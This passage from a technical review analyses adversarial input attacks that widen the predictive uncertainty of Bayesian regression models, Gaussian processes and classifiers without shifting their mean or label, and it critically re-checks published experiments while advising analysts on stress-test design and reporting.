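The variance can increase fourfold only if σ_p² is at least 3σ² + 4v₀. In a noisy problem, where σ_p² equals σ² and v₀ is a tenth of σ², the variance can grow by a factor of at most 1.8, whatever the budget. In a problem with little noise, where σ² is 1% of σ_p² and v₀ is half the noise variance, the factor can reach 67.

The variance can also approach its limit over a short distance. With the squared exponential kernel, the covariance between two function values falls off as exp(−d²/2), where d is the distance between the inputs in units of the kernel's length-scale. Two length-scales away from a single noise-free record, the epistemic variance is 98% of σ_p². Extra records in a well-covered region lower v₀ but not the limit, so they do not push the required input further away as they do in linear regression. Records that fill the gaps within the attacker's reach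 do protect the model.

A fixed mean makes the attack harder, because the predictive mean returns to the prior mean far from the data. An attacker who wants to preserve an unusual forecast has to stay where the data still support it. For a prior mean of zero and a predictive mean m, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

epistemic variance ≤ σ_p² − m²/(y_T'K_T⁻¹y_T),

where y_T holds the T training results and K_T their covariance matrix, including the noise. If the model describes the data well, the denominator is around T. With ten results and a forecast 1.5 prior standard deviations from the prior mean, the limit falls from σ_p² to about 0.78σ_p². With a single nonzero result there is no room at all, since any two inputs with the same mean also have the same variance. With thousands of results this inequality hardly restricts the attacker, although the actual position of the records still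 may.

An analyst can also bound the variance within a given budget. Patanè and colleagues take a box of permitted inputs and use simpler functions to bound the covariance between any input in the box and each training record from above and below. They then solve a convex quadratic program for the smallest amount that the data could subtract from the prior variance, which gives a guaranteed upper limit on the epistemic variance anywhere in the box. Splitting the box into smaller ones tightens the bounds on the covariances. The method covers most common kernels, including the squared exponential, Matérn and periodic families. It does not require the mean to stay fixed, so the limit may overstate the variance that a fixed-mean attack can reach but will not understate it.

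Patanè and colleagues developed the variance bounds for classification, where the variance affects the class probabilities. For regression, they call a model robust if its mean moves by no more than a chosen amount within the box. A Gaussian process can meet that definition even if an attacker can make its variance many times larger, so certifying the model as robust in this sense does not show whether it is exposed to a fixed-mean attack.

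### Noise that depends on the input

Arce and colleagues state that manipulating the inputs cannot influence the noise variance. This is true of all the regression models they test, each of which uses one noise variance for every input. *Regression* makes the same assumption in its standard linear model. But some models let the noise vary, for instance because electricity demand is harder to forecast on very cold days than on mild ones. If the noise variance is a function σ²(x), the attacker needs

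σ²(x*) + v₁ = k[σ²(x) + v₀].

As the training set grows, v₀ and v₁ shrink towards zero at any fixed pair of inputs. The attacker then only has to find an input with the same mean and k times the noise, and more data no longer protects the defender.

Suppose μ is proportional to (−1, 2) and the noise variance doubles with each unit of the first feature. Raising the first feature by two units and the second by one leaves the mean unchanged and quadruples the noise variance. This shift is about 2.2 units long (√5), regardless of the number of training records. With constant noise and 700 records, the attacker needed an input 46 units from the origin. The altered input may also lie well inside the range of the training data, where a leverage check would not detect it.

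The attack fails if the noise depends on the input only through the mean. In Poisson regression, a common model for counts, the noise variance equals the mean for any given coefficients. Its posterior average therefore equals the predictive mean, so an attacker who holds that mean fixed can raise only the epistemic variance. If the outcome is either 0 or 1 and the predicted probability of a 1 is p, the mean is p and the total predictive variance is p(1 − p), so the attacker cannot change the total variance without changing the mean.

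## Setting up the stress test when no formula is available

For a Bayesian neural network, no formula gives the permitted input that widens a prediction most, so an analyst has to search for it numerically using draws from the posterior. The search needs an objective, a number that measures how close a candidate input comes to what the attacker wants. The objective in the published attacks does not hold the mean fixed, so a stress test that uses it can score well and still be poor evidence about fixed-mean attacks. Numbers below without a named study are calculated from the formulas.

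### Matching a target distribution

Arce and colleagues have the attacker begin with a target distribution and then look for the permitted input whose prediction comes closest to it:

minimise KL(target ‖ prediction at x*), subject to ‖x* − x‖ ≤ ε.

This KL divergence is the average, over outcomes y from the target, of

log target(y) − log p(y | x*),

where p(y | x*) is the model's predictive density at the altered input. It is zero when the two distributions agree, and it grows when outcomes that are common under the target are rare under the prediction.

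When both distributions are normal, the divergence has a closed form. Let A be the variance of the target, V the variance of the prediction at x*, and d the distance by which the mean has drifted. Then

KL(target ‖ prediction) = ½ log(V/A) + (A + d²)/(2V) − ½.

For an attack meant to quadruple the variance without moving the mean, V is A/4 and d is zero at the genuine input, so the divergence there is 0.81 in any units. An attack that reaches the target exactly reduces it to zero.

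This formula covers linear regression with known noise variance. If the modeller estimates the variance instead, the prediction is a Student-t distribution, and Arce and colleagues point out that the divergence between two Student-t distributions has no closed form. Even a linear regression may therefore require sampling. If the target is normal, some divergence always remains, because no input can turn a Student-t prediction into a normal one.

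### Trading the mean for variance

Suppose the original prediction is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and the target has mean 0 and variance 4. One permitted input raises the variance to 4 but moves the mean by 1. Another keeps the mean at 0 but raises the variance only to 2. The divergence is 0.125 for the first input and 0.153 for the second, so the search picks the first, which fails as a fixed-mean attack.

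The KL divergence is not symmetric, and swapping its arguments gives

KL(prediction ‖ target) = ½ log(A/V) + (V + d²)/(2A) − ½.

The two inputs now switch order, with the drifting input scoring 0.125 and the exact one 0.097. In the original direction, the penalty for a drift of d is d²/(2V), which shrinks as the prediction widens, whereas in the reversed direction it is d²/(2A) at any width.

Reversing the divergence changes how much the mean can drift for a given gain in variance, but it does not hold the mean fixed. The input that reaches variance 4 still scores better than the one that reaches 2 as long as its mean drifts by less than 0.88, compared with 1.11 in the original direction. Naveiro and colleagues note that Carreau and colleagues used both directions in their poisoning attacks, which targeted a posterior rather than a prediction.

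The conflict disappears if the attacker can reach the target within the budget, because both divergences are zero at the target and positive elsewhere. But a realistic budget will often be too small. Because the drift is squared, a very small drift adds almost no penalty, and the search will accept it for any gain in variance.

The amount of drift depends on the model. In the running example, the forecast has mean 100 and variance 100. Suppose the best fixed-mean input within the budget reaches a variance of 200, and each unit of upward drift adds another 10 to the variance. The search then ends at a mean of 103.7 and a variance of 237, or at 103.5 and 235 with the divergence reversed.

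The drift stays small where the mean responds strongly to the input. In the earlier regression with ten records, if μ is about (−1, 2) and the input lies along μ, the best two-unit shift moves the forecast by only 0.04 standard deviations of the noise. An analyst can't know in advance which case applies. Arce and colleagues say that in one test, the gain in variance may have made up for an unintended shift in the mean.

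### Estimating the gradient from posterior draws

Without a closed form, the attacker improves the input step by step, following an estimate of the gradient. Write θ for all the unknown parameters and ∇ for the derivatives with respect to the altered input. Arce and colleagues show that the gradient of the divergence is the average, over outcomes y from the target, of

−E[∇p(y | x*, θ)] / E[p(y | x*, θ)],

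where both expectations are over the posterior for θ. The obvious estimate takes M posterior draws, averages the top and the bottom, and divides. Each average is right in expectation, but their ratio is not.

Goda, Hironaka and colleagues (2020), in *Unbiased MLMC stochastic gradient-based optimization of Bayesian experimental designs*, encountered the same kind of ratio when choosing the most informative experiment. They proved that, under certain conditions, the bias from estimating it with M draws shrinks in proportion to 1/M. With few draws, the bias can lead the search away from the best design. In their test problem the best design was at about 1.05, but the estimate with a single draw follows a different function, which keeps rising as the design value increases.

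For a variance attack, a single draw is worse still. In linear regression with a noise variance of 1, the search would then minimise

½(A + d² + epistemic variance),

apart from a constant, so it would narrow the prediction that it is supposed to widen. Suppose the target variance is 4, the mean is fixed and the epistemic variance is small. The true objective then falls by 1.5 for each unit of added epistemic variance. With M draws, the estimated slope is on average −1.5 + 2/M. That is +0.5 with one draw, −0.5 with two and −1.48 with a hundred. A hundred draws are plenty in this simple case. In a large network, where most parameter draws may give a particular y almost no probability, the ratio is much less stable and the bias lasts longer. An analyst who uses too few draws could conclude that a vulnerable model is safe.

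Multilevel Monte Carlo removes the bias. Let G(M) be the ratio estimated from M draws, with its minus sign, and let the number of draws double at each level, so that level ℓ uses M₀2^ℓ. The exact gradient is then the sum

E[G(M₀)] + E[G(2M₀) − G(M₀)] + E[G(4M₀) − G(2M₀)] + …

The sum never ends, but the attacker can pick one term at random, estimate it and divide by the probability of having picked it. The average over many such picks is the whole sum. Each step of the search goes as follows:

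1. Draw an outcome y from the target distribution.
2. Pick a level ℓ with probability ω_ℓ, which is proportional to 2^(−τℓ).
3. Take M₀2^ℓ posterior draws and compute the ratio from all of them, then from each half separately. At level 0, compute it only once.
4. Subtract the average of the two half-sample ratios from the full ratio, and divide the result by ω_ℓ. At level 0 there is nothing to subtract.
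5. Repeat the picking of levels R times, average the results and move x* a small distance against the gradient. If x* has left the permitted region, bring it back to the nearest permitted point.

Using both halves cancels the largest sampling errors in the subtraction, because the halves' numerators and denominators average to those of the full sample. Goda and colleagues conjecture that if the attacker subtracted the ratio from only one half, the squared size of the corrections would shrink no faster than the number of draws grows. No choice of τ would then keep both the variance of the estimate and the computation it requires finite.

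The expected number of posterior draws per step is

R × M₀ × (1 − 2^(−τ)) / (1 − 2^(−(τ−1))).

The average number of draws per step is finite only if τ is greater than 1. It is about 2.2 × R × M₀ at τ = 1.5 and about 8 × R × M₀ at τ = 1.1. With R = 10 and M₀ = 16, the average at τ = 1.5 is about 350 draws.

A larger τ takes less computation but makes the deep levels so rare that the estimate becomes erratic. At τ = 1.5, the attacker picks level 5 about once in 280 times and then multiplies its correction by 280. Goda and colleagues show that if the average squared correction shrinks like 2^(−αℓ), τ should also be below α to keep the variance of the estimate finite. In their theory α is at most 2, and they measured about 1.64 in their test problem, so τ = 1.5 is below the limit there but 1.9 is not. Arce and colleagues give only the lower limit and set τ by trial to balance computation and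 variance.

The proof also assumes that the gradient of the log-density is bounded, which is not true of a normal regression. Arce and colleagues checked their estimates against exact gradients in a two-feature regression and saw no sign of bias. An analyst with a different model should repeat that check on a simplified version whose gradient has a formula.

An evasion attack doesn't change the posterior, so the analyst can run MCMC once, store a large set of draws and use them at every step. A poisoning attack changes the posterior at every step, so it needs fresh draws each time, which Naveiro and colleagues identify as the main computational burden of their method. They also warn that MCMC draws are correlated and only approximately follow the posterior, so the gradient estimates are no longer guaranteed to be exactly unbiased. This applies to stored draws as well as fresh ones.

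### Targeting the mean and the variance directly

Arce and colleagues describe a second kind of attack, which moves the expected value of any chosen function of the outcome towards a target value. They use it on means, expected profits and class probabilities. It could also serve a fixed-mean variance attack if the attacker chose two functions, y and (y − m)², where m is the original mean, and set their targets to m and A. The objective is then

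d² + (V + d² − A)².

The second function is centred on m because the plain average of y² also grows when the mean moves away from zero. Naveiro and colleagues demonstrate this problem for poisoning.

This objective is easier to estimate than the KL divergence. Its gradient is a product of expectations instead of a ratio, so two independent batches of draws give an unbiased estimate with a fixed amount of computation per step. The attacker also doesn't have to choose a shape for the target, which avoids the mismatch between normal and Student-t distributions. In linear regression with no drift, the gradient of the centred second moment is 2Λ⁻¹x*. An attacker with the exact formula would start from this same direction, then remove the part that moves the mean.

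With equal weights on the two terms, the mean can still drift, because a drift of d adds d² to the centred second moment and so partly counts as spread. Multiplying the first term by a large weight fixes this. The table applies each objective to the invented forecast above, where every unit of drift adds 10 to the variance. It gives drift in original standard deviations and variance in multiples of the original, because the balance between the two terms depends on the units.

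| Objective | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| KL(target ‖ prediction) | 103.7 | 237 |
| KL(prediction ‖ target) | 103.5 | 235 |
| Two moments, equal weights | 108.9 | 289 |
| Two moments, weight of 100 on the mean | 100.2 | 202 |
| Mean fixed exactly | 100.0 | 200 |

With equal weights, the moment objective shifts the mean more than twice as far as either divergence does, but with a weight of 100 it comes close to the true fixed-mean result.

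There appears to be no published test of this two-part target on altered inputs. Naveiro and colleagues tested a version of it by deleting and duplicating training records. *Adversarial Attacks on Probabilistic Autoregressive Forecasting Models* (Dang-Nhu, Singh and colleagues, 2020) alters inputs to move the expected value of any one statistic of a forecast to a target. Because the method targets only one statistic, the mean can shift when the target is a different statistic.

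*Confidential Guardian* (2025) studies a different method with a similar goal, in which an institution trains its own model to be falsely uncertain about certain people. In a synthetic regression, an extra training penalty pushes the predicted variance towards 4 for inputs between −3 and −2, where the true noise variance is only about 0.05 to 0.11. The inputs stay genuine, so the experiment doesn't show what an outsider could do by altering them.

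### An attacker who is unsure of the model

A gray-box attacker may have several candidate models in mind, differing in their priors, features or architecture. Arce and colleagues suggest giving candidate i a weight πᵢ, the attacker's belief that it is the right one, and attacking the averaged prediction

p(y | x*) = Σ πᵢ pᵢ(y | x*).

This adds one step to the algorithm, which must pick a candidate model according to the weights before drawing that model's parameters. If the attacker can see some of the real model's outputs, they can update the weights with Bayes' rule. The list of candidates can also be infinite, with a continuous prior replacing the weights. In the paper's own gray-box experiments, the attacker works from a single substitute model.

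Averaging has a pitfall when the goal is variance. The variance of the averaged prediction is

Σ πᵢVᵢ + Σ πᵢ(mᵢ − m̄)²,

where mᵢ and Vᵢ are candidate i's mean and variance, and m̄ is the average of the means. The second sum measures disagreement between the candidates, and no single model reports it. Suppose there are two equally likely candidates, each with a variance of 1, and the altered input moves one mean up by 1.73 and the other down by 1.73. The averaged prediction has the original mean and a variance of 4, exactly as the attacker wanted. But the defender runs only one of these models, so its variance has not changed and its mean is off by 1.73 standard deviations.

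It is safer to compute the objective for each candidate model separately and average the scores. The attacker then has the harder task of finding an input that widens every candidate's prediction without moving its mean. In linear regression, each candidate has its own μ, and the shift must be perpendicular to all of them. With eleven adjustable features, three candidates with different coefficients leave eight independent directions, while a single candidate would leave ten.

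### Sampling noise

Even a white-box attacker has to estimate the model's predictions from a finite number of draws. Däubener and Fischer (2022), in *How Sampling Impacts the Robustness of Stochastic Neural Networks*, studied how this affects attacks on classifiers that average over random draws. The attacker computes a direction from one set of draws, but the classifier later predicts with another set, for which the best direction is slightly different. The larger the angle between the two directions, the further the attacker has to move the input to change the label. Using more draws to compute the attack reduces the angle and strengthens the attack, but it can't remove the angle entirely because the classifier's own draws still vary.

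For a fixed-mean attack, sampling noise also makes the mean drift. Suppose an attacker on a linear regression estimates μ by averaging N posterior draws and moves perpendicular to the estimate. If the attack starts at the average input and quadruples the variance, the true mean typically drifts by about

√(3/N)

standard deviations of the noise. That is 0.17 with 100 draws and 0.05 with 1,000, whatever the size of the training set.

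The strength of the attack also depends on how the attacker computes the gradient. Dang-Nhu and colleagues compared two estimators on forecasts of share prices and electricity consumption. The score-function estimator weights each sampled outcome by how its log-probability changes with the input, and it is very noisy. The reparametrisation estimator, which produced stronger attacks, writes each outcome as a mean plus a standard deviation times a standard normal draw, then differentiates the outcome itself. Arce and colleagues recommend it for linear regression with normal noise. An analyst should use it wherever the model allows, since a weak search makes a model look more robust than it is.

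Noise can also make an attack look more effective than it is. A search tends to settle on inputs that look good partly because of the particular draws it used, so the analyst should evaluate the final input with new draws. Naveiro and colleagues do this in their spatial regression, where they report posteriors from separate MCMC runs. With 1,000 independent draws from a normal prediction, the estimated variance has a standard error of about 4.5% of the true variance. The error is larger with the same number of correlated MCMC draws.

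### What to report

A KL divergence cannot tell a reader which kind of attack succeeded. In the running example, the three results below all halve the divergence from the fourfold target, from 0.81 to 0.40:

| Mean | Variance | Chance of exceeding 120 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 140 | 4.5% |
| 110 | 200 | 24% |
| 118 | 400 | 46% |

The power-line operator who refuses connections when this chance is above 5% would still accept the applicant in the first case. The operator would refuse in the other two cases, but a monitor on the mean might have detected the shift.

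An analyst should therefore report three quantities separately for each attacked input, and never the KL divergence alone:

- **Mean drift**, in standard deviations of the original prediction.
- **Variance ratio**, the predictive variance after the attack divided by the variance before it.
- **Attack budget**, including the type of distance, the scale of the features and which of them the attacker could change.

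It helps to set a tolerance for drift in the mean before running the test, such as a tenth of a standard deviation, and then report the largest variance ratio found within that tolerance at each budget. Arce and colleagues plot attack success against the budget, and the same kind of plot works with one curve for the drift and another for the variance ratio. The report should also include the worst cases, because an average over many inputs can hide a few very vulnerable ones.

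The largest ratio found is a lower bound on the exposure, because the search may have stopped at a local optimum. The analyst should run the search from several starting points and report how many. For models with a formula or a guaranteed upper limit, such as linear regression and many Gaussian processes, comparing the search result with the formula's value or the limit shows how much the search could have missed.

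## What tests on regression models found

No published test on a regression model has shown an altered input that quadruples the predictive variance without moving the mean. Only Arce and colleagues appear to have attempted this, on simulated data with two features. Their attacks on real data aimed to double the mean as well as quadruple the variance, and they mostly moved the mean. The checks below are calculations that apply the earlier formulas to the published set-ups, not results that the paper reports.

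### Same mean, four times the variance

Arce and colleagues did not expect the attack to work on a model trained on 700 records with independent features, because nearly all of its predictive variance is noise that the input cannot affect. They report that a shift of two units left the variance unchanged. This is consistent with the formula, which allows a rise of less than 1%.

They then cut the training set to ten records and attacked the input (0.43, 0.33). Most of the altered inputs moved away from the training data, as the formula predicts, and the variance rose but fell short of the target. They note that even doubling the variance would take the input well outside the training data. They plot the prediction for ε = 2 without giving its mean or variance. For ten typical records, the best fixed-mean shift of length 2 multiplies the variance by 1.54. This would cut the KL divergence by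 60%, from 0.81 to 0.32, but move the variance only 18% of the way to its target.

Arce and colleagues also tried the fixed-mean attack with an outside attacker who had a different data set from the same source and a tighter prior for the coefficients. They found no successful attack at any budget. They do not give the size of the training set for this test, but they say the white-box attacker did better, which suggests they used the training set of ten.

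The attack's complete failure is slightly surprising. An outsider who has ten records of their own and shifts the input by two units would typically move the defender's mean by about 0.8 standard deviations of the noise. That adds about 0.2 to the divergence, while the wider prediction removes about 0.49. Most such attacks should therefore get closer to the target even though the mean moves. The result may be specific to this pair of data sets, so it doesn't prove that secrecy is enough.

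### The test with correlated features

Arce and colleagues report one success with a large sample, which consisted of 1,000 generated records with the two strongly correlated features described earlier. They put the correlation at about 0.98, although their covariance matrix gives 0.99. Starting from (0.35, 0.35) with ε = 2, the attack raised the variance but also shifted the mean, an effect they call unintended. They conclude that attacks on the variance can succeed despite a large sample if the features are highly correlated.

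Because the mean moved, this would not count as a fixed-mean attack even if the rise in variance were as large as they suggest. It also conflicts with the closed form. The covariance matrix of the features has eigenvalues of 29.87 and 0.134. The smaller one belongs to the direction (0.82, −0.58), in which the first feature rises while the second falls, and about which the data say least. With a noise variance of 1, a standard normal prior and the same split as before (700 of the 1,000 records for training), the precision in that direction is

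1 + 700 × 0.134 ≈ 95.

The starting point lies 0.08 units along this direction, so a two-unit shift brings it to 2.08. The epistemic variance there is 2.08²/95, or about 0.046, which gives the limit of about 5% stated earlier. If the mean must stay fixed, the limit is 1.1%, only slightly more than the 0.8% for independent features. To quadruple the variance, the attacker would need a shift of about 17 units, or about 35 with the mean fixed.

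The limit never exceeds about 4.6% at any noise variance, because more noise makes the coefficients less certain but also raises the variance that the attacker has to multiply. Chance differences between samples of 700 records change the precision by only about 5%. Training on all 1,000 records would lower the limit further.

The reported direction of the attack is just as hard to explain. Arce and colleagues say that most inputs moved parallel to the regression coefficients, the direction that changes the mean fastest. Moving an input two units in that direction shifts the mean by about 4.5 standard deviations of the noise and adds about 10 to the KL divergence. The extra variance could reduce the divergence by at most 0.07. A search that minimised the divergence would have moved the mean by about 0.01 standard deviations and raised the variance by about 1%.

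The reported result cannot be reconciled with the described set-up. One possible explanation, though only a guess, is that the model learned from far fewer records than stated. With ten records, a two-unit shift could nearly triple the variance, and the fitted coefficients might differ a lot from the true ones.

A simpler test, in which the attacker only wants to move the mean, has a similar mismatch. For the basic simulation, Arce and colleagues report that a shift of about 0.2 moved the predictive mean from −0.5 to 1.9, and that a shift of about 0.3 reached the target of 3. By their formula, the mean can move by at most the size of the shift, ε, times the length of the coefficient vector, μ. With coefficients of −1 and 2, that length is about 2.24, so a shift of 0.2 can move the mean by only 0.45, and reaching 3 takes a shift of nearly 1.6. The reported figures would require coefficients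 about five times as large.

The code is public, so someone could settle both questions by printing the fitted coefficients, the number of training records, and x'Λ⁻¹x before and after the attack. Until then, the correlated case is weak evidence that a large training set does not protect a model. The earlier calculation for standardised features is a better reason to worry about correlation.

### Twice the mean and four times the variance

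Arce and colleagues also attacked linear regressions on three public data sets: 4,898 white wines with a quality score, 768 buildings with their heating loads, and 20,640 records of Californian house values. The noise variance was unknown, and the target was a normal distribution with twice the original mean and four times the original variance. They report the average KL divergence from the target at each budget:

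| Data set | ε = 0 | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 20.02 | 11.31 | 8.41 |
| Energy | 31.51 | 24.44 | 15.84 |
| Housing | 4.00 | 0.82 | 0.89 |

They read the falling numbers as evidence that the attack manipulates predictive uncertainty. To see how much of the fall concerns the variance, split the divergence between two normal distributions into two parts:

KL = [½ log(V/A) + A/(2V) − ½] + d²/(2V).

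A is the target variance, V is the variance of the prediction, and d is the distance between the predictive mean and the target mean. The part in brackets depends only on A and V. Before the attack V is A/4, so this part is 0.81 for every data set, which is 4% of the starting value for wine, 3% for energy and 20% for housing. The rest comes from the distance between the means, which is about 6.2 standard deviations for wine, 7.8 for energy and 2.5 for housing. For wine, the target mean is close to 12, while the quality scores run from 3 to 8.

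This split alone doesn't prove that the attack worked by moving the mean, because a wider prediction also shrinks the second part, which has V in its denominator. Quadrupling the variance for wine without moving the mean would reduce the divergence from 20.02 to about 4.8, a larger drop than in the experiment.

A second set of results helps to separate the two effects. Arce and colleagues also measured how far each attacked prediction had moved from the original one. Suppose that at ε = 0.2 the variance did not change at all. The divergence from the original prediction is then s²/2, where s is the movement of the mean in standard deviations. For wine the reported divergence is 1.30, so s is about 1.6. This leaves the mean about 4.6 standard deviations short of its target, and 4.6²/2 plus the width part of 0.81 gives about 11.3, which matches the reported 11.31. The other data sets match too:

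| Data set | KL from the original prediction | Movement of the mean | KL from the target, if the variance did not change | KL from the target, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 1.30 | 1.6 | 11.32 | 11.31 |
| Energy | 0.47 | 1.0 | 24.38 | 24.44 |
| Housing | 2.85 | 2.4 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

These figures are averages over many inputs, so a few inputs could still have had large changes in variance despite the match. But if the variance for wine had risen by 10%, the calculation would give about 10.2 instead of 11.3. So at this budget the attack moved the mean and barely changed the width of the predictions. The housing result is the clearest, because the remaining divergence is almost exactly the part due to width.

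At ε = 0.5, the same calculation gives 15.4 for energy, close to the reported 15.84. For wine it gives 3.5, well below the reported 8.41. A higher variance would widen this gap, so a more likely explanation is that the attack moved some wines much further than others.

For housing, the calculation gives 3.3 but the reported figure is 0.89, so an unchanged variance cannot explain the result. If every record had responded alike, the variance would have risen to about 2.7 times the original, and the mean would have overshot its target by more than two standard deviations. That would be odd for a search that penalises overshooting, and uneven results or separate runs could also explain the figure. Even if every record did respond alike, the mean moved by 4.7 standard deviations.

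The search may also have been weak at this budget. The divergence for housing was no lower at ε = 0.5 than at 0.2, although the larger budget allows every input that the smaller one does.

Attacks aimed only at the mean moved it easily. The target was twice the average response. On the housing data, a budget of 0.2 cut the typical distance to the target from 2.27 to 0.36, and a budget of 0.5 cut it to 0.025. On the wine data, the typical prediction error rose from 0.90 to 2.04 and then 4.75 at the same two budgets. A defender who later learned the true outcomes would notice errors of that size.

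### A small neural network on the wine data

Arce and colleagues attacked a Bayesian neural network with three hidden units, trained on the wine data, again aiming to double the mean and quadruple the variance. With ε = 0.7, the predicted chance that one wine scores above 7.5 rose from nearly zero to more than 0.9. They report that the mean shifted significantly and the variance increased notably.

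An attack on the variance alone could not have done this, because widening a normal prediction never moves the chance of a score above 7.5 past one half. If the standard deviation stays at 0.75, the attacker has to push the mean to about 8.5 to raise that chance above 90%, and 8.5 is higher than any score in the data. If the standard deviation doubles, the mean has to reach 9.4, because extra variance lowers the chance once the mean is above 7.5.

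The winery's attack on its expected profit used the same network and needed ε = 0.5 to raise that profit from about 1.4 to the target of 3. A cruder method, which estimates the gradient once and moves every feature up or down by ε, needed a larger ε and gave less stable results. With eleven features, that step is 3.3ε long unless the attacker shortens it.

The paper lists the altered indicators for one of these profit attacks, with ε = 0.3. All eleven original values lie between 0 and 1, which suggests that Arce and colleagues rescaled each indicator to its range in the data. If they did, no wine in the data has a value below 0, so a simple range check would catch the attack's change to the fourth indicator, from 0.006 to −0.127. The attack with ε = 0.7 may move the indicators more than twice as far.

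### Attackers with partial knowledge

Arce and colleagues tested four gray-box attackers on the wine network. One did not know the network's architecture, and another had only a third of the training data. Of the eleven features, the third attacker knew only the seven most predictive, and the fourth only the seven least predictive. They ran each attack four times from slightly different starting points.

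When the goal was a profit of 3, the attacker who knew everything except the architecture did about as well as a white-box attacker. At ε = 0.5, the typical distance from the target was 0.43 for the attacker with the seven best features, 0.73 for the one with a third of the data and 1.36 for the one with the seven worst features. When the goal was twice the mean and four times the variance, only the attacker with the seven worst features did much worse than the white-box attacker, with a final KL divergence of 19.63.

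This seems to contradict the simulation, where an outsider could not carry out the fixed-mean attack at all. The difference in goals is enough to explain it, at least for a roughly linear model. Suppose the attacker's estimate of μ points 20 degrees away from the true direction. Moving along the estimate to raise the mean still achieves 94% of the possible effect (the cosine of 20 degrees), but moving at right angles to it to hold the mean fixed may shift the mean by 34% as much as a direct attack would (the sine). The wine results are therefore weak evidence about whether a fixed-mean attack transfers from one model to another.

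At small budgets, the attacker with the seven best features came closer to the target than the white-box attacker. The white-box attacker could have chosen the same inputs, so its search had not found the best ones. The white-box results on this network are therefore lower bounds on what an attacker could achieve.

### Replications and later tests

No independent group appears to have repeated any of these regression tests. Naveiro and colleagues alter the training records, not the inputs, so their work is not a replication.

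*A unifying Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2025), a later paper from the same group, tested fully connected Bayesian networks trained on the wine and energy data by variational inference. One attack targeted the entropy of the prediction, a measure of its spread. At ε = 2 it raised the typical prediction error from 0.75 to 15.63 on wine and from 2.32 to 8.11 on energy. A standard attack on the prediction error had nearly the same effect, raising it to 15.19 and 8.55. The entropy attack therefore moved the mean a long way, even though it was meant to change the spread.

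On wine, the variance probably changed far less than the mean. Arce and colleagues also report the average negative log-likelihood, which is large when outcomes fall far outside the predicted range. For a normal prediction it is

½ log(2πV) + (squared error)/(2V).

The square of the original error, 0.56, serves as an estimate of V before the attack. With the error at 15.63, the formula gives about 218 if the variance stayed the same and about 56 if it quadrupled. The reported value of 185 suggests that the variance rose by closer to 20% than to 300%, though this is a rough estimate because it assumes one variance for every wine.

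Neither paper tests a Gaussian process. Most of the evidence comes from linear regressions, but the earlier formulas suggest that a fixed-mean attack may be more practical against a Gaussian process.

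## Lowering a classifier's confidence without changing its label

A fixed-mean variance attack makes sense when a model predicts a quantity such as electricity demand. A classifier predicts a category, and categories such as "cat" and "dog" have no mean. A yes/no outcome does have a mean, but the mean determines the variance, so an attack can't change the variance while keeping the mean fixed. Attackers therefore keep the predicted label fixed and try to lower the classifier's confidence in it. Figures below without a named study are calculated from the formulas.

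### Yes/no outcomes

Code a yes as 1 and a no as 0, and let p be the predicted probability of a yes. The mean is then p and the variance p(1 − p), as noted earlier, so an attack that leaves p alone changes neither. It cannot change a decision about a single case either. The expected utility of any action is

(1 − p) × (utility if no) + p × (utility if yes),

which depends on the prediction only through p.

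The attacker can still change how the variance divides into noise and epistemic variance. Let q be the probability of a yes under one posterior draw of the parameters, so that p is the average of q. The law of total variance gives

p(1 − p) = E[q(1 − q)] + Var(q).

The second term, the epistemic variance, measures how much the predicted probability varies across draws. Suppose half the draws give a loan applicant a 75% chance of repaying and the other half give 85%. Then p is 0.8, the total variance is 0.16 and the epistemic variance is 0.0025. If an attack moves the two probabilities to 70% and 90%, p stays at 0.8, but the epistemic variance quadruples to 0.01, an increase of 0.0075, and the noise variance falls by the same amount.

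A rule that defers when the draws disagree would react to this. So would a forecast that adds up many cases, because the draws can be wrong about all of them together. Take a lender with 100 such applicants, and suppose the draws disagree about every applicant in the same way. The expected number who repay is 80 before and after the attack, but the variance of that number is

100 × E[q(1 − q)] + 100² × Var(q),

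which rises from about 41 to 115. A fixed-mean attack is therefore possible on the total even though it is impossible on each case, but the attacker has to alter all 100 applications.

Holding p fixed is also harder than holding the mean of a linear regression fixed. Bayesian logistic regression computes a linear score x'β and turns it into a probability with an S-shaped curve. The perpendicular shift from linear regression widens the distribution of the score without moving its centre, but the curve flattens at both ends, so the wider distribution pulls p towards one half. By a standard approximation, raising the variance of the score from nearly 0 to 4 lowers p from 0.80 to about 0.70. To keep p at 0.80, the attacker would also have to raise the average score from 1.39 to about 2.22. If the posterior for the score is symmetric, p never crosses one half, so the perpendicular shift alone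 lowers the model's confidence without changing its label.

### Several classes

With more than two classes, the label is the class with the highest probability, and the *confidence* is that probability. Two further measures of uncertainty are entropy and mutual information. The formula for the entropy is

H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ.

The *predictive entropy*, the entropy of the averaged prediction, is zero when one class has all the probability and ln K when all K classes are equally likely (about 2.30 for ten classes). The *mutual information* is the predictive entropy minus the average entropy of the predictions from individual posterior draws. It is zero when all draws give the same probabilities and grows as they disagree more. In the loan example, the predictive entropy stays at 0.50 while the mutual information rises from 0.008 to 0.032.

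An attacker with several classes to work with can keep the top label and flatten the rest. In this invented example, a model reads a handwritten seven correctly in all three cases:

| Predicted probabilities | Confidence | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.91 for seven, 0.01 for each other digit | 91% | 0.50 |
| 0.47 for seven, 0.45 for one, 0.01 for each other digit | 47% | 1.08 |
| 0.19 for seven, 0.09 for each other digit | 19% | 2.27 |

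A rule that defers when confidence is below 50% would send both altered images to a person, but one that defers when entropy is above 1.5 would send only the last.

The averaged probabilities do not show where the uncertainty comes from. In the last row, every posterior draw may give the same flat prediction. The mutual information is then zero, and the uncertainty comes from ambiguity in the image, according to the model. Alternatively, each draw may put all its probability on one digit, which is seven for 19% of the draws. The uncertainty is then epistemic, with a mutual information of 2.27.

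Keeping the label fixed is a much weaker condition than keeping the mean fixed. The label is the same throughout a region of inputs, so the attacker can move in any direction until the input reaches the region's edge, whereas a fixed mean confines the attacker to a surface. The successful attacks below are therefore weak evidence that anyone could widen a regression forecast without moving its mean. They matter most where the defender monitors only labels or accuracy, since monitoring the probabilities would reveal the top one falling from 91% to 19%.

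### The handwritten-digit experiment

Arce and colleagues attacked a Bayesian neural network with two hidden layers of ten units each. They trained it by variational inference on the MNIST digits and also showed it images of the letters A to J from the notMNIST dataset. The network has no class for letters, so a useful measure of uncertainty should be low for digits and high for letters. Without an attack, the entropy followed this pattern.

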